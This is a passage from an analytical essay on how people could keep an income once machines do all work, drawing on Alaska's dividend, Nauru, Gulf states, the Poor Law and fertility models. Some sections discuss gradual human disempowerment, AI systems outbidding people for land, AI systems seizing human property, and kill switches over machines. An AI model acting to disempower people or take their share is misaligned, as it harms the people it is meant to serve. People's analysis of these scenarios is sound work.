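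### A small share of a very large output

Owners might also pay because they care, at least slightly, about the people they pay. Suppose a single owner controls all output and gives 99% of the weight to their own welfare and 1% to everyone else's. Suppose also that welfare is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of income adds the same amount to it, whether from $10,000 to $20,000 or from $10 billion to $20 billion. The owner then gives away the share x that maximises

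0.99 × ln(1 − x) + 0.01 × ln(x).

The answer is x = 0.01, or 1% of output. The recipients then have 1 unit and the owner has 99, so a little more income would do the recipients 99 times as much good as it would do the owner, which exactly offsets the owner's bias.

If output is a hundred times today's, 1% of it equals all of today's output, so people with no power could live on that share about as well as humanity does now. The Astral Codex Ten essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers a similar possibility, that even with less redistribution than today, a tiny basic income plus private charity might let the poor live very well. This is a serious reply to the revolt model because it applies even when a revolt has no chance of succeeding.

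This result depends on the owner valuing extra wealth less as they get richer. Some owners may want the thousandth unit of wealth as much as the first, perhaps because a rival is building an army or claiming territory. Such an owner gives away a fixed amount however much output grows, so the share given away shrinks towards zero.

The number of owners also matters. If a hundred equal owners have the preferences in the formula and each decides alone, each relies partly on the others to give. Together they give about 0.01% of output, which in the rich economy is only 1% of today's output. All hundred would prefer a 1% tax on each of them. Mildly generous owners therefore need a government, or something like one, to make their generosity effective.

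A more serious weakness is that people need land and energy, and these may become more expensive as output grows. Suppose the recipients spend half their income on things that use a lot of both, such as food and housing. If their prices rise tenfold, a basket that costs 1 today will cost 5.5, and a gift equal to all of today's output will buy 18% of today's living standard. If they rise a hundredfold, in line with output, the basket will cost 50.5 and the gift will buy about 2%, and making everything else free would barely change this.

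In the textbook formula in the previous section, land rents rise as fast as output. One per cent of output then buys the use of about 1% of the land, and 1% of the Earth's land surface, divided among eight billion people, is less than 200 square metres each. People could adapt by eating factory-made food and living in towers. The owner in the formula would not give more because of this hardship. With logarithmic welfare, a price rise lowers the recipients' welfare by the same amount whatever the size of the gift, so the best gift is still 1%. An owner more sensitive to severe poverty would give more.

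### Losing influence without a seizure of power

In these models, someone decides whether to pay, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their share without anyone making that decision. At present, people influence the economy, the state and culture deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence all three because none of them can function without human work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is stronger but easy to overlook, because nobody has seen a society without it.

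Cafés exist because people earn wages and can spend them on coffee. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper machines gains an advantage, so its competitors have to follow. Young people then stop training for jobs that machines may soon do, which makes machines even more attractive to employers. As wages disappear, most household spending disappears too, and production shifts towards what the remaining buyers want. Some of those buyers may be AI systems making purchases for other AI systems.

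The state has looked after its citizens partly because it needed their taxes, military service and everyday compliance. If AI companies provide the revenue and machines provide the security, the state has less reason to look after them. AI systems may also come to draft and interpret laws that are too complicated for people to follow or challenge.

Customs and beliefs have always needed people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to each other, so such a belief no longer has to disappear. The belief that every person deserves a share of what machines produce is also part of culture, and it could fade if machines do most of the writing and advising.

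Kulveit and colleagues object that having the state tax the machines and pay everyone would move the problem to the state. Taxpayers have some influence over a government because it needs their money. When it no longer does, and they depend on it for everything, they lose that influence and the government gains power over them.

The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. Suppose that dividends in Rosa's country start at 80% of output, output grows by 5% a year, and the dividend and the number of residents stay the same. After sixty years, dividends make up only about 4% of output. Residents still receive as much as before, but they direct only a tiny part of the economy. This is relative disempowerment, and it would look like prosperity. It becomes absolute if those who control the other 96% outbid residents for farmland and electricity. Firms might also stop making some things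 that only people need.

In the interview, Duvenaud expected a long comfortable period before this happened, because land and energy would become scarce only after the machine economy had doubled many times. The danger would come once they were scarce, because an acre that supports a few people could instead run perhaps millions of digital minds. Others might find those minds more deserving, and the people's use of the acre would start to seem "criminally decadent". Duvenaud compared this to the common argument that property taxes are good because they push elderly people out of houses that are too big for them.

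Wiblin replied that people would surely have secured an agreement by then, and that AI systems would lose very little by leaving the Earth alone because it holds a negligible share of the resources in space. Duvenaud asked who could make such an agreement. A unified government can protect a forest next to a growing city, but without one, whoever lives beside the forest has a strong reason to take the next piece of it. Wiblin suggested that AI systems could be built to enforce agreements that all parties had inspected. Duvenaud agreed that this might become possible, but thought the outcome would depend on whether people still had influence when it did. Wiblin's argument shows that a unified machine civilisation could protect people while giving up little, but Duvenaud's argument is about a civilisation whose members are still competing with each other.

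Duvenaud also expected politics to get worse in the meantime. If a basic income were people's only income, they could get ahead only by persuading the government to pay their group more, so many would become full-time activists. Governments would then have a reason to weaken them. A strictly equal dividend would reduce this problem, since no group could gain at another's expense. But people would still have reason to fight over who counts as a claimant, and any rule would favour whoever multiplied fastest under it.

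### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, feedback only makes things worse, because economic power brings political power, which brings more economic power. Jedlička argues that people would notice what was happening, interpret it and organise against it. They might do so well before the technology matured, because expecting it can be enough to cause upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". Outcomes would also differ between countries. The European Union, with its tradition of social protection, might absorb job losses that caused open conflict elsewhere.

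Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines from 1830. Neither movement stopped the machines for long, but Acemoglu and Robinson list both among the disturbances that came before the British Reform Act of 1832. Resistance can fail at its immediate aim and still help win a lasting political concession.

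The critique is convincing about the transition. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but mostly to explain how an automated state could suppress it, and no state could fully rely on automation for this before full automation. The critique is less convincing about Marc's lifetime, because the Luddites and the people in Jedlička's other historical cases lived in economies that needed their labour and under governments that needed human soldiers. Differences between countries may not last either, if countries that spend heavily on their people fall behind those that don't.

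### When nobody gains by investing in people

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) argues that a government that depends on taxing its people builds schools, roads and reliable courts because it gains when they become more productive. Similarly, a technology company that is short of engineers offers perks such as laundry service to attract them. Once AI can do the work, neither expense brings a return. Drago and Laine name the problem after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. They propose treating a steep rise in the share of government revenue from corporate taxes, as governments come to rely on AI companies, as a warning sign. That share averaged 11.5% in OECD countries, most of them rich, in 2022.

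Drago and Laine add that a state that taxed AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind other states. Suppose all output that doesn't go to people goes into new machines, and a state that gives its people nothing grows by 10% a year. A state that gives them 6% of output would grow by 9.4%, and after fifty years the economy of the state without transfers would be about a third larger. If the transfers took 28% of output, growth would be 7.2%, and the economy without transfers would end up 3.6 times as large. Transfers would therefore put a state at a severe disadvantage in the early decades, when they take a large share of output, and at a much milder one later. An agreement between states to tax machines at similar rates would matter most in those early decades.

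Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, had earlier made a related argument about wealth, which became a chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*. Today a rich person cannot simply buy success. Talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often committed to their own projects, so those without money can bargain with those who have it. AI workers can be copied without limit and have no competing projects of their own, so money would buy results directly. Existing wealth would then determine who had power, and people without it would have no way to rise. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a passage from Laine's blog saying that, in the best case, the world would resemble a richer, more unequal and far more static Norway. But a static society that began with generous payments might keep them, since no newcomer could rise to power and abolish them.

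*Populectomy.ai* makes the darkest prediction, that mass civilisation will end if a small elite can eliminate its rivals with machines alone. It argues that large societies exist because killing many people has always required many willing helpers, who do not want to be killed themselves, so cooperation has been the better choice. Machines that replaced those helpers would remove this reason to cooperate. The danger comes from human motives rather than those of AI systems, and some people survive, whereas in gradual disempowerment people in general lose control.

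This argument identifies the loss of an obstacle to mass killing but gives much less explanation of why anyone would want to kill. If the population receives 1% of output, an owner who eliminated it would become about 1% richer. Even slight reluctance to kill, or slight fear of how other owners would react, would outweigh that gain. There is also no military reason to attack people who contribute nothing to a rival's army. The motive becomes stronger if land is scarce, or if the owners think the population might one day help a rival faction overthrow them. Fondness for humanity would not necessarily protect everyone. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a critical reply to an essay that gives AI systems reasons to preserve humanity, points out that conserving the three-toed sloth requires a few thousand sloths, not a billion.

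### Trade, property and leverage

Matthew Barnett is more hopeful about relations between people and AI systems than about wages. He has argued that AI systems whose aims differ from ours would usually do better to trade with people than to fight them, because war destroys things both sides want. *How to Count AIs* refers readers to the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who defend rights for AI systems partly because those rights could make people safer. An AI system that can own things and enforce contracts has something to lose if the legal order breaks down.

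Trade in labour would not protect Marc, whose work may be worth a few cents an hour, so the argument has to rest on property. *Epistle to the Successor*, a text addressed to a future AI, advises it to respect others' property so that others will respect its own. This has some force. If people own 1% of everything and AI systems own the other 99%, seizing the human share would gain the AI systems 1% of everything. It would be a mistake if it made their own holdings less secure and so reduced their value by a little over 1%.

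Human property would be safe if seizing anyone's property made everyone's insecure. But AI systems might agree that only productive owners have secure rights, and then they could take the human share without threatening each other's property. Governments have at times confiscated the property of one unpopular group while the property of others stayed safe. Owners who contribute nothing are an obvious target for such an exception, which supports Zvi's doubt that property claims will last indefinitely.

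A group whose property is secure can still lose much of its influence. Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land, had political connections and could see the Industrial Revolution happening, but mostly failed to share in the new wealth.

One alternative is to restore some of the leverage people lose when their labour becomes worthless. Epoch AI's *Controlling the Capital After AGI* describes basic income as a possibly fragile equilibrium and discusses kill switches that would let people turn off some of the machines. In the opening example, if people could credibly threaten to shut down machines producing 20 of the 100 units of output, the owners would pay up to 20 to prevent it, even if a revolt had no chance of succeeding. But the owners would then have a reason to build machines without switches.

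The form of Marc's claim may matter as much as its size. If he holds shares in the machines under the same law that protects every other owner, taking his shares threatens those owners too. If he instead relies on a parliament to vote him $40,000 each year, strong property rights do not protect his payment and may protect the owners from the tax that funds it. A stable order would preserve whatever claims people held when it began, so people who held none would still have none. Trammell and Patel expect that in a very stable world, where heirs keep whatever they inherit, only a steeply progressive global tax on capital or unusual generosity by the rich could prevent extreme inequality.

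## The record of income paid without work

No country has reached full automation, but governments, tribes and parishes have often paid people an income they had not earned by working. The money came from oil, phosphate, casinos and local property taxes. None of these cases matches Marc's, because somebody's labour was always still in demand. But they show what payers did when money ran short or recipients lost bargaining power.

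### Alaska's dividend

Alaska is the closest case to Rosa's country, because a public fund there pays every eligible resident the same amount. In 1976 Alaskans voted by about two to one to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar revenue into a Permanent Fund. The state constitution forbids spending the fund's principal, but it doesn't mention a dividend. The legislature created the dividend by ordinary law, and the state first paid it in 1982.

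*Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (Winfree, 2017), a state Supreme Court opinion, sets out the formula for Alaska's dividend. Officials take 21% of the fund's net income over the past five years, reserve half of that for dividends, and split this half equally among eligible residents. In 2016 the legislature approved about $1.36 billion under this formula, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed nearly half of it. Each recipient got $1,022, about half of what they had expected. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula entitled residents to the money automatically. The court ruled that the dividend needs a new appropriation every year and that a governor can veto it like other spending.

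The formula is still law, but the state no longer follows it. The Alaska Legislature's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026) shows that the governor asked for $2.37 billion for this year's dividends, the House approved $992 million, and the final budget provided $674 million, enough for $1,000 each. Recipients also got a one-off $200 for energy costs, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Keithley's *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (2026), a column arguing for larger dividends, puts the amount due under the formula at about $3,900. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000 but bought more than three times as much.

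The fund itself has done well. *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (Alaska News, 2026) reports that it is worth $91.9 billion and that its payment to the state made up about two thirds of unrestricted revenue. About 18% of that payment went to dividends and most of the rest to public services. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax. When oil prices collapsed after 2014, the state could cut services, introduce a tax or shrink the dividend, and shrinking the dividend required only a veto. Extra oil money has not restored the formula either, although *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimated $600 million or so of it this fiscal year.

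A smaller dividend costs every recipient the same number of dollars. A family of four that receives $1,200 per person instead of $3,900 loses $10,800, which is 27% of a $40,000 income but less than 3% of a $400,000 one. Keithley quotes the economist Matthew Berman, who called the cut "the most regressive tax ever proposed". An income tax would fall mostly on the better off, so they have a reason to prefer the cut.

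*Revisiting The Permanent Fund Compact* (Johnston, 2026) summarises a public debate held in April on the dividend. Representative Carolyn Hall acknowledged research suggesting that the dividend reduces poverty in Alaska by roughly 20%, but argued that paying it in full would leave most state departments without money. Representative Will Stapp defended the dividend as a limit on government, arguing that legislators have to justify spending against a cheque that voters can see. He had still voted to cut it to $1,500, and received profane and sometimes violent messages for doing so. A constitutional amendment could settle the matter, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Legislators who want the dividend in the constitution block reforms of the fund that leave it out, and their opponents block any that include it.

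Most adults who receive the dividend can vote, yet the payment fell to about a quarter of the amount set by the formula. Elected politicians found it easier to cut the payment than to introduce a tax. The constitution has protected the fund's principal for fifty years, but the dividend rests on ordinary law, which failed to protect it in the first serious budget crisis after oil prices fell. Rosa's generation would therefore need to entrench the payment as well as the fund, and even then voters might prefer to spend the money on hospitals.

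### Funds that grew and a fund that vanished

Other resource funds avoid this dispute by paying nothing to individuals. According to Johnston, Texas spends its fund's payments on schools, and Wyoming spends its own on general services without Alaska's annual fight. Norway puts money from its much larger oil fund into the national budget. The fund held about 21 trillion kroner at the end of 2025, roughly $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each resident. Under a 2001 guideline, governments should spend only the fund's expected real return, which they first estimated at 4% a year and have estimated at 3% since 2017.

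Withdrawing three per cent of Norway's fund each year would provide about $10,700 per resident. To pay everyone $40,000 a year at the same withdrawal rate, Norway would need about $1.3 million per resident, nearly four times what it has. Even the most successful fund of this kind is therefore far too small to replace wages.

Norway's parliament could abandon the guideline by a simple majority, and governments have exceeded it in bad years such as 2020. The guideline has probably lasted because Norway had a stable democracy and an effective tax system before it found oil in 1969. Norwegians also still work and pay high taxes, so the government does not depend entirely on the fund.

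Nauru, a Pacific island of about ten thousand people, had none of these advantages. It became independent in 1968 and soon took over its phosphate mines. In the 1970s its income per person was among the highest in the world. Citizens paid no income tax and got free health care and schooling, landowners received royalties, and foreign workers did much of the mining. The government put part of the revenue into trust funds meant to support the island after the phosphate ran out. Around 1990 these held more than A$1 billion, or over A$100,000 per resident.

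Within fifteen years almost all of the money was gone. Successive governments bought hotels and office towers, subsidised an airline with far more seats than passengers, and backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. They also lost some of the money to fraud. The government borrowed against the assets to cover its deficits, and in 2004 its creditors seized the properties, including a skyscraper in Melbourne.

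Payments to the claimants in Nauru stopped without anyone deciding to stop them. The cabinet controlled the money, published few accounts, and faced no rule like Norway's that limited withdrawals. Unlike phosphate, machines can be rebuilt, but a fund that owns machines can still borrow too much or buy the wrong ones. Nauru set up a new trust fund in 2015, and this time foreign donors, including Australia, help to govern it.

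### Payments at a ruler's discretion

The Gulf monarchies share oil income mainly through government jobs, free services, cheap fuel and help with housing. Roughly four in five employed Kuwaiti citizens work for the state, many in posts it does not need to get its work done. The ruling families can raise or cut these benefits largely as they choose.

The Gulf monarchies' behaviour in 2011 fits the theory that rulers pay to prevent revolt. As uprisings spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and pay. Kuwait's emir gave each citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,600, officially to mark two national anniversaries. But discontent can delay a cut without preventing it. After oil prices fell, the Saudi government cut public employees' allowances in 2016, then restored them seven months later amid public complaints. In 2020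 it ended a cost-of-living allowance and tripled value-added tax to 15%, and it did not back down.

Iran's payment reached more than 70 million people, far more than any of these. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the subsidised prices of fuel and bread and began paying residents 455,000 rials each a month, then about $45. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei, in *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (2018), put the payment at about 28% of median income per person. They compared households that received it at different times and in different amounts relative to their incomes, and found no evidence that it made people work less.

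The government then left the amount unchanged for over a decade. By early 2022 prices had risen roughly tenfold, so the payment had lost about nine tenths of its value without officials having to announce a cut. It was worth around $1.50 at the market exchange rate. In May 2022, when the government removed further subsidies, it introduced new payments of three to four million rials a month for most people, and inflation then began to erode those too.

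This kind of erosion can happen without oil sanctions or Iranian politics. At 20% inflation, a fixed payment loses 84% of its value in ten years, and even at 3% it loses 59% in thirty. The models of revolt suggest that a cautious payer would choose such a slow decline. Linking the payment to prices would prevent it, but only if the payer doesn't control the price index or the law.

### Whether oil weakens democracy

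The Gulf states raise the broader question of whether people lose control of a government that gets its revenue from oil and does not need to tax them. Political scientists have argued about this for a quarter of a century. Their research is the closest thing to a statistical test of the fear that a state funded by machines would stop listening to its citizens.

Michael Ross, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil exports harm democracy. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic five years later, after controlling for income, religion and other factors. He found some support for three explanations: governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can afford larger security forces, and their people may not move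 into the kinds of skilled work that encourage political organisation.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons cannot separate the effect of oil from the effects of other differences between, say, Saudi Arabia and Denmark. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they used data going back as far as 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as their dependence on oil and minerals grew. They also compared the changes in resource-rich countries with those in neighbours that lacked resources. They found no sign of a harmful effect, and some of their estimates suggested a "resource blessing".

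Comparing a country with its own past removes fixed differences of history and culture, but it can miss oil's effect on democracy. If a monarchy has the lowest possible democracy score when it discovers oil, and still has it seventy years later, oil seems to have had no effect, even if the country would have become a democracy without it. The comparison with neighbours is meant to catch such cases. In the Middle East, though, oil states have given money to neighbouring governments and employed many workers from those countries, so the neighbours do not show what the region would look like without oil.

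In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis but allowed the effect of oil to differ before and after the 1970s. Until that decade, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised their oil industries, just as prices soared. Andersen and Ross found that oil wealth did make transitions to democracy less likely in the later period. Choosing a dividing date after seeing the data can produce false patterns, but there is a good historical reason for this one.

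Oil money that reaches an authoritarian government probably helps it survive, but there is little evidence that oil turns established democracies into dictatorships. That would be good news for Rosa's country if it was democratic when the machines took over. However, the evidence from oil states may not apply to a fully automated state, because oil states still need people to staff their offices and armies.

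Alaska suggests that a milder version of the problem can occur in a democracy. At the April debate, Senator Robert Myers argued that because the state relies on oil and investment income, its legislators have no institutional reason to care whether the private economy grows. New residents need schools and police but add almost nothing to revenue. Myers said that household income had grown more slowly in Alaska since 1984 than in any other state, though the oil industry's decline could also explain much of the slow growth.

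### Who counts as a claimant

A payer can also save money, or pay the remaining claimants more, by removing some people from the list. Kuwait has done this on a large scale. The emir suspended parliament in May 2024, and by the following May the government had stripped more than 37,000 people of citizenship, according to a count by the news agency AFP. At least 26,000 were women, most of whom had become Kuwaiti by marriage. The government said it was dealing with fraud and illegal dual nationality. It promised the women would keep their social benefits, but they lost their political rights and with them any formal means of holding the government to that promise.

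Democratic communities can face a similar temptation. Under a 1988 law, Native American nations in the United States may pay part of their casino profits to their members if the federal government approves the plan. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina, which has about 16,000 members, has divided half its casino profits equally among them since the late 1990s. Each adult received about $4,000 a year at first, and the amount later more than doubled. Adults in the Shakopee Mdewakanton Sioux Community, a tribe of a few hundred people near Minneapolis, received much more, around $84,000 a month each, according to court records that the *New York Times* reported in 2012.

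Tribal governments decide who is a member, and federal courts have mostly stayed out of these decisions since the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*. If a tribe shares a fixed sum equally and removes a fifth of its members, everyone else's payment rises by 25%. David Wilkins and Shelly Hulse Wilkins, in *Dismembered* (2017), counted about eighty nations that had expelled members in recent decades, some of them hundreds at a time. Critics often blame casino money, while tribal leaders usually say they are correcting errors in old membership rolls. Some expulsions took place in tribes that paid members little or nothing, so feuds between families and political factions must explain part of what happened.

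The Cherokee case shows that a community can also keep paying for decades without such a purge. Its members elect the government that makes the payments, and the income comes from outsiders who gamble. But the vote protects only current members, because anyone who is expelled loses both the vote and the payment. Marc's country would be safer if no government could take away a resident's status, or if a court independent of the other claimants had to approve each removal.

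### The English Poor Law

The longest record comes from England, where from about 1600 each parish had to tax local property and support its own poor. By 1802–03 relief cost about 2% of national income and reached more than a tenth of the population. Many recipients were old, sick or widowed, but parishes in the south and east also topped up farm workers' wages. In 1795 magistrates meeting at Speenhamland in Berkshire set a minimum income that rose with the price of bread and the size of the family. When a large loaf cost one shilling, a labourer was entitled to an income of three shillings a week for himself, plus one and a half shillings each for his wife and children.

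Thomas Malthus attacked the whole system in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He argued that if parishes support families, poor people will marry without being able to provide for children, and the population will grow while the supply of food does not. The extra money will only raise the price of food, which will drive more independent workers onto relief. In this way, he wrote, the laws "create the poor which they maintain". In the 1803 edition he proposed phasing out relief gradually. Parliament would announce that no child born after a certain date would ever be entitled to it, while existing claimants would keep their support.

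Parliament passed a harsher reform in 1834, after a royal commission blamed relief for idleness, low wages and large families. The new law aimed to make able-bodied people enter a workhouse to get help. Conditions inside were to be worse than those of the poorest independent labourer. The law was never fully enforced, but spending on relief fell from about £6.3 million in 1834 to £4.0 million in 1837, partly because good harvests made bread cheaper.

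Parliament cut farm workers' relief only four years after the Swing riots began, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that unrest wins concessions. The electoral reform of 1832 helps to explain the cut. It gave the vote to much of the middle class, who paid for relief, but not to the labourers who received it. Extending the vote can therefore leave people who receive relief worse off if they remain excluded.

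Historians have since rejected much of the commission's case. Mark Blaug, in *The Myth of the Old Poor Law and the Making of the New* (1963), argued that relief was mostly a response to low wages and seasonal unemployment and had not caused them. The economic historian George Boyer added that relief was useful to farmers in grain-growing areas, who needed many workers at harvest and few in winter. Relief kept the workers nearby, and every ratepayer in the parish shared the cost. In those areas, then, relief depended partly on a need for labour, which full automation would remove.

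However, Boyer agreed with Malthus about births. *Malthus Was Right after All* (1989) compares parishes in south-eastern England around 1830 and finds that, after allowing for differences in wages, housing and other conditions, birth rates were higher where parishes paid child allowances. James Huzel had found in 1980 that parishes with allowances did not have higher birth or marriage rates, and that abolishing the allowances did not bring the fall in births that Malthus's argument implies.

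Boyer's comparison controls for more of the other influences on births, but it can't rule out that parishes adopted allowances because they already had many large, poor families. National figures don't settle the matter. English fertility peaked around 1816 and had fallen a good deal before the 1834 reform, so the reform can't have started the decline. The allowances may have raised births somewhat in the parishes that paid them, but there is little sign of the runaway growth Malthus feared.

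The rule in Rosa's country, an equal dividend for every resident, would be a much stronger test. Each newborn would add $40,000 a year to the family's income, however rich the parents were. A Speenhamland child added half as much to the family's guaranteed income as the labourer himself, and only if the family was poor.

### People who already live without work

Matt Bruenig, an American writer on welfare policy, argues that none of this calls for new ideas. His essay *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026), in the online magazine The Argument, points out that much of the population earns little from either labour or capital. Children, pensioners, carers, students, and sick or unemployed people need income from somewhere else. The essay's editor, John Thomason, adds that most Americans do not have a job at any given time, which is true if one counts children.

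Rich countries already have ways to support people without work. Governments can tax high incomes to pay for pensions, child allowances, health care and unemployment benefits, and they can own more of the country's capital for the public. According to Bruenig, Americans already move from a job to joblessness over 60 million times a year, and AI would add to a problem that welfare states can already handle. Bruenig also doubts that a few AI companies will capture most of the gains, because customers can easily switch to cheap or free models. The essay *We may miss the sweatshops*, from The Argument, adds that automation weakens the standard objection that generous benefits discourage work, since this matters less if the economy no longer needs the work.

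This explains convincingly how to pay people, since a government that can send a pension to a retired bookkeeper can send a dividend to Marc. It explains less well why the government would keep doing so, because most people without jobs today have close ties to work. Children have working parents and will probably work themselves. Pensioners have paid contributions for decades, and the workers who now support them expect the same treatment later. Unemployed people usually find another job, and many carers live with somebody who earns. Workers who vote for these benefits are largely insuring themselves and their families. Marc has none of these ties, because he has never worked and never will, and neither will anyone he knows.

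The history of American welfare suggests that such ties matter. Social Security pays pensions to people who have worked, and its benefits rise automatically with prices. Congress has protected it through decades of budget disputes. Cash aid for poor families with children, many of whose parents had no job, fared much worse. In 1996 Congress imposed work requirements and time limits and replaced the old programme with a fixed federal grant of about $16.5 billion a year. Inflation has since roughly halved the grant's value. The aid reached 68 of every 100 poor families with children in 1996 and 21 in 2020, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group. Recipients' lack of work was not the only cause, because racial hostility towards them also played a part.

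Current opinion is consistent with this record. In polling by Blue Rose Research that Bruenig cites, 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and only 17% favoured direct income support. The respondents live in an economy full of jobs, and their views might change if there were none to create. As full automation approached, more voters would depend on the payments, and a majority that did so would have a strong interest in defending them. Yet Alaska's voters had that interest too, though their payment was only a small part of their income.

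### Whether people without work stay politically active

A majority of claimants can defend the dividend only if they vote and organise. The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science's *Previous unemployment influences voter turnout says Oxford study* reports Leo Azzollini's finding that people who had lost a job were 9% less likely to vote than people who had never been unemployed. The gap was 13% in areas where unemployment was low and 6% where it was high. Azzollini attributes this to stigma, which is weaker when many others are in the same position. If that is right, joblessness might do little harm to turnout in a country where nobody has a job.

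*Personal crises reduce voter turnout, but may prompt other political action* (Dean, 2024) reports research finding that Americans who had gone through several disruptions, such as unemployment, eviction and the loss of health insurance, were less likely to vote but sometimes took part in politics in other ways. In both studies, people had usually lost income as well as work, so neither shows what someone living on a generous dividend would do. Retired people are a useful check because they have no jobs but fairly secure incomes. In the United States, they vote at higher rates than any other age group.

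A study from Austria is less encouraging. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel visited Marienthal, a village whose textile factory had closed. People had far more free time, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before, and subscriptions to the Social Democratic newspaper fell by 60% even though the unemployed could get it at a reduced price. The villagers were also very poor, so the study can't separate the effects of idleness and poverty.

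*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India on what people would lose along with their jobs. Interviewers asked workers whether they would quit in return for a guaranteed income, starting at 60% of their pay and rising in steps. About three quarters said they would quit for an income equal to their pay, but 20% refused even 120%. The share who refused was 23% among people who valued their jobs mainly for a sense of purpose and 14% among those who worked mainly for the money. Because the offer was hypothetical, the answers may exaggerate either group's resolve. The Indian respondents, who were the most reluctant to quit, were mostly urban graduates.

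The survey covers political attitudes and voting intentions, not whether people vote, protest or join parties. Workers who thought AI would probably replace them were no more likely to support right-wing or populist parties. Those who expected AI to damage jobs across their industry were more pessimistic about its effect on politics, especially if they valued work for more than pay. In Britain they were also more likely to think the system was rigged. Jacobs stresses that none of these links proves cause and effect, since pessimistic people may expect the worst from both AI and politics.

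The workers' answers about free time may be the most relevant to Marc's country. When asked how they would live on a basic income after losing their jobs, 57% of the purpose-driven workers mentioned volunteering or caring for others, and 79% of those who worked for the money mentioned leisure or travel. People with time to volunteer also have time to organise, though they might not use it to protect their dividends.

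### Horses

Writers on automation often compare workers to horses. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the early 1980s that the role of human labour would shrink as that of horses had when tractors arrived. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about three million by 1960. Even a horse that cost nothing to buy had to be fed, so farmers had no use for one once a tractor could do the same work for less than the cost of the feed.

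The comparison illustrates well how wages can fall below the cost of living. It also shows that a population can collapse within half a century without anyone planning to eliminate it. Farmers and hauliers each bought a tractor or a truck, sold some of their animals for slaughter, and stopped replacing the rest.

The comparison with horses fails as a forecast of human numbers because owners decided whether horses bred, and they stopped breeding them when the expected return on a foal fell. People decide for themselves whether to have children, and most parents do not expect a child to earn back what it costs. Horses also had no savings, votes or legal claims, so when they lost their work they lost everything they received. A dividend is meant to prevent this by giving people an income that does not depend on work.

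Horse numbers have since recovered to more than six million, about twice the 1960 figure, even though tractors have kept improving. People keep horses for riding, racing and company, and many live better than plough horses did. Their owners still decide how many foals are born, and in the "Zookeeper" future others could likewise decide how many people are born.

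## Population theory on provision and births

Economists have modelled the decision to have children since 1960, when Gary Becker proposed treating children as something parents value and give up other things for. In this approach, the price of a child is the cost of the goods it needs plus the parents' time, valued at the wage they could have earned. *Economic Theories of Fertility Choice* (Hannusch and Yum, 2026) reviews the models that grew out of this idea.

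Suppose a child needs $200,000 of goods and 10,000 hours of care. If Rosa can earn $30 an hour as a bookkeeper, a child costs her $500,000 in goods and lost wages. If she can earn $60, it costs $800,000. A higher wage also gives her more to spend, so in theory she could have more children or fewer. In the United States, the higher cost seems to have outweighed the higher income. Hannusch and Yum show that in seven cohorts of Americans, born between 1828 and 1948, richer households had fewer children than poorer ones, and that births fell from cohort to cohort as incomes rose.

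### The price of an hour without wages

A wage measures the value of someone's time only if they would otherwise be working. Under full automation, Marc's labour may be worth ten cents an hour, so 10,000 hours of care would cost him only $1,000 in lost wages, and by that measure children would be cheaper than ever. But Marc would otherwise be playing football or listening to music, and he might not give up an hour of that for less than $15. At that rate, he would be giving up leisure worth $150,000 to him. If an hour with a child is what he would most enjoy anyway, he gives up nothing.

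Births would therefore depend on how good the other uses of time are. Suppose goods are so cheap that only time matters, and a couple maximises

b × ln(leisure) + g × ln(children),

where b and g are the weights they put on each, and every child takes a fraction τ of their free time. Their best number of children is

g / (τ × (b + g)).

With g = 1, b = 4 and τ = 10%, the couple has two children. If better entertainment raises b to 7, they have 1.25. If machine childcare also halves τ, they have 2.5. These invented numbers show that births could rise or fall, depending on whether machines improve leisure faster than they take over the work of raising children. The dividend doesn't appear in the formula because a richer couple still has only 24 hours in a day.

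In Marc's country, if the fund pays a child's dividends to the parents, they receive $720,000 by the time the child is eighteen, far more than the $200,000 in goods the child needs. Under this rule, if Marc has no children, money is not the reason. If the fund instead kept each child's dividends in trust until adulthood, parents would have to pay the $200,000 themselves. The payment rule could therefore affect births as much as the size of the dividend.

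### What provision would change

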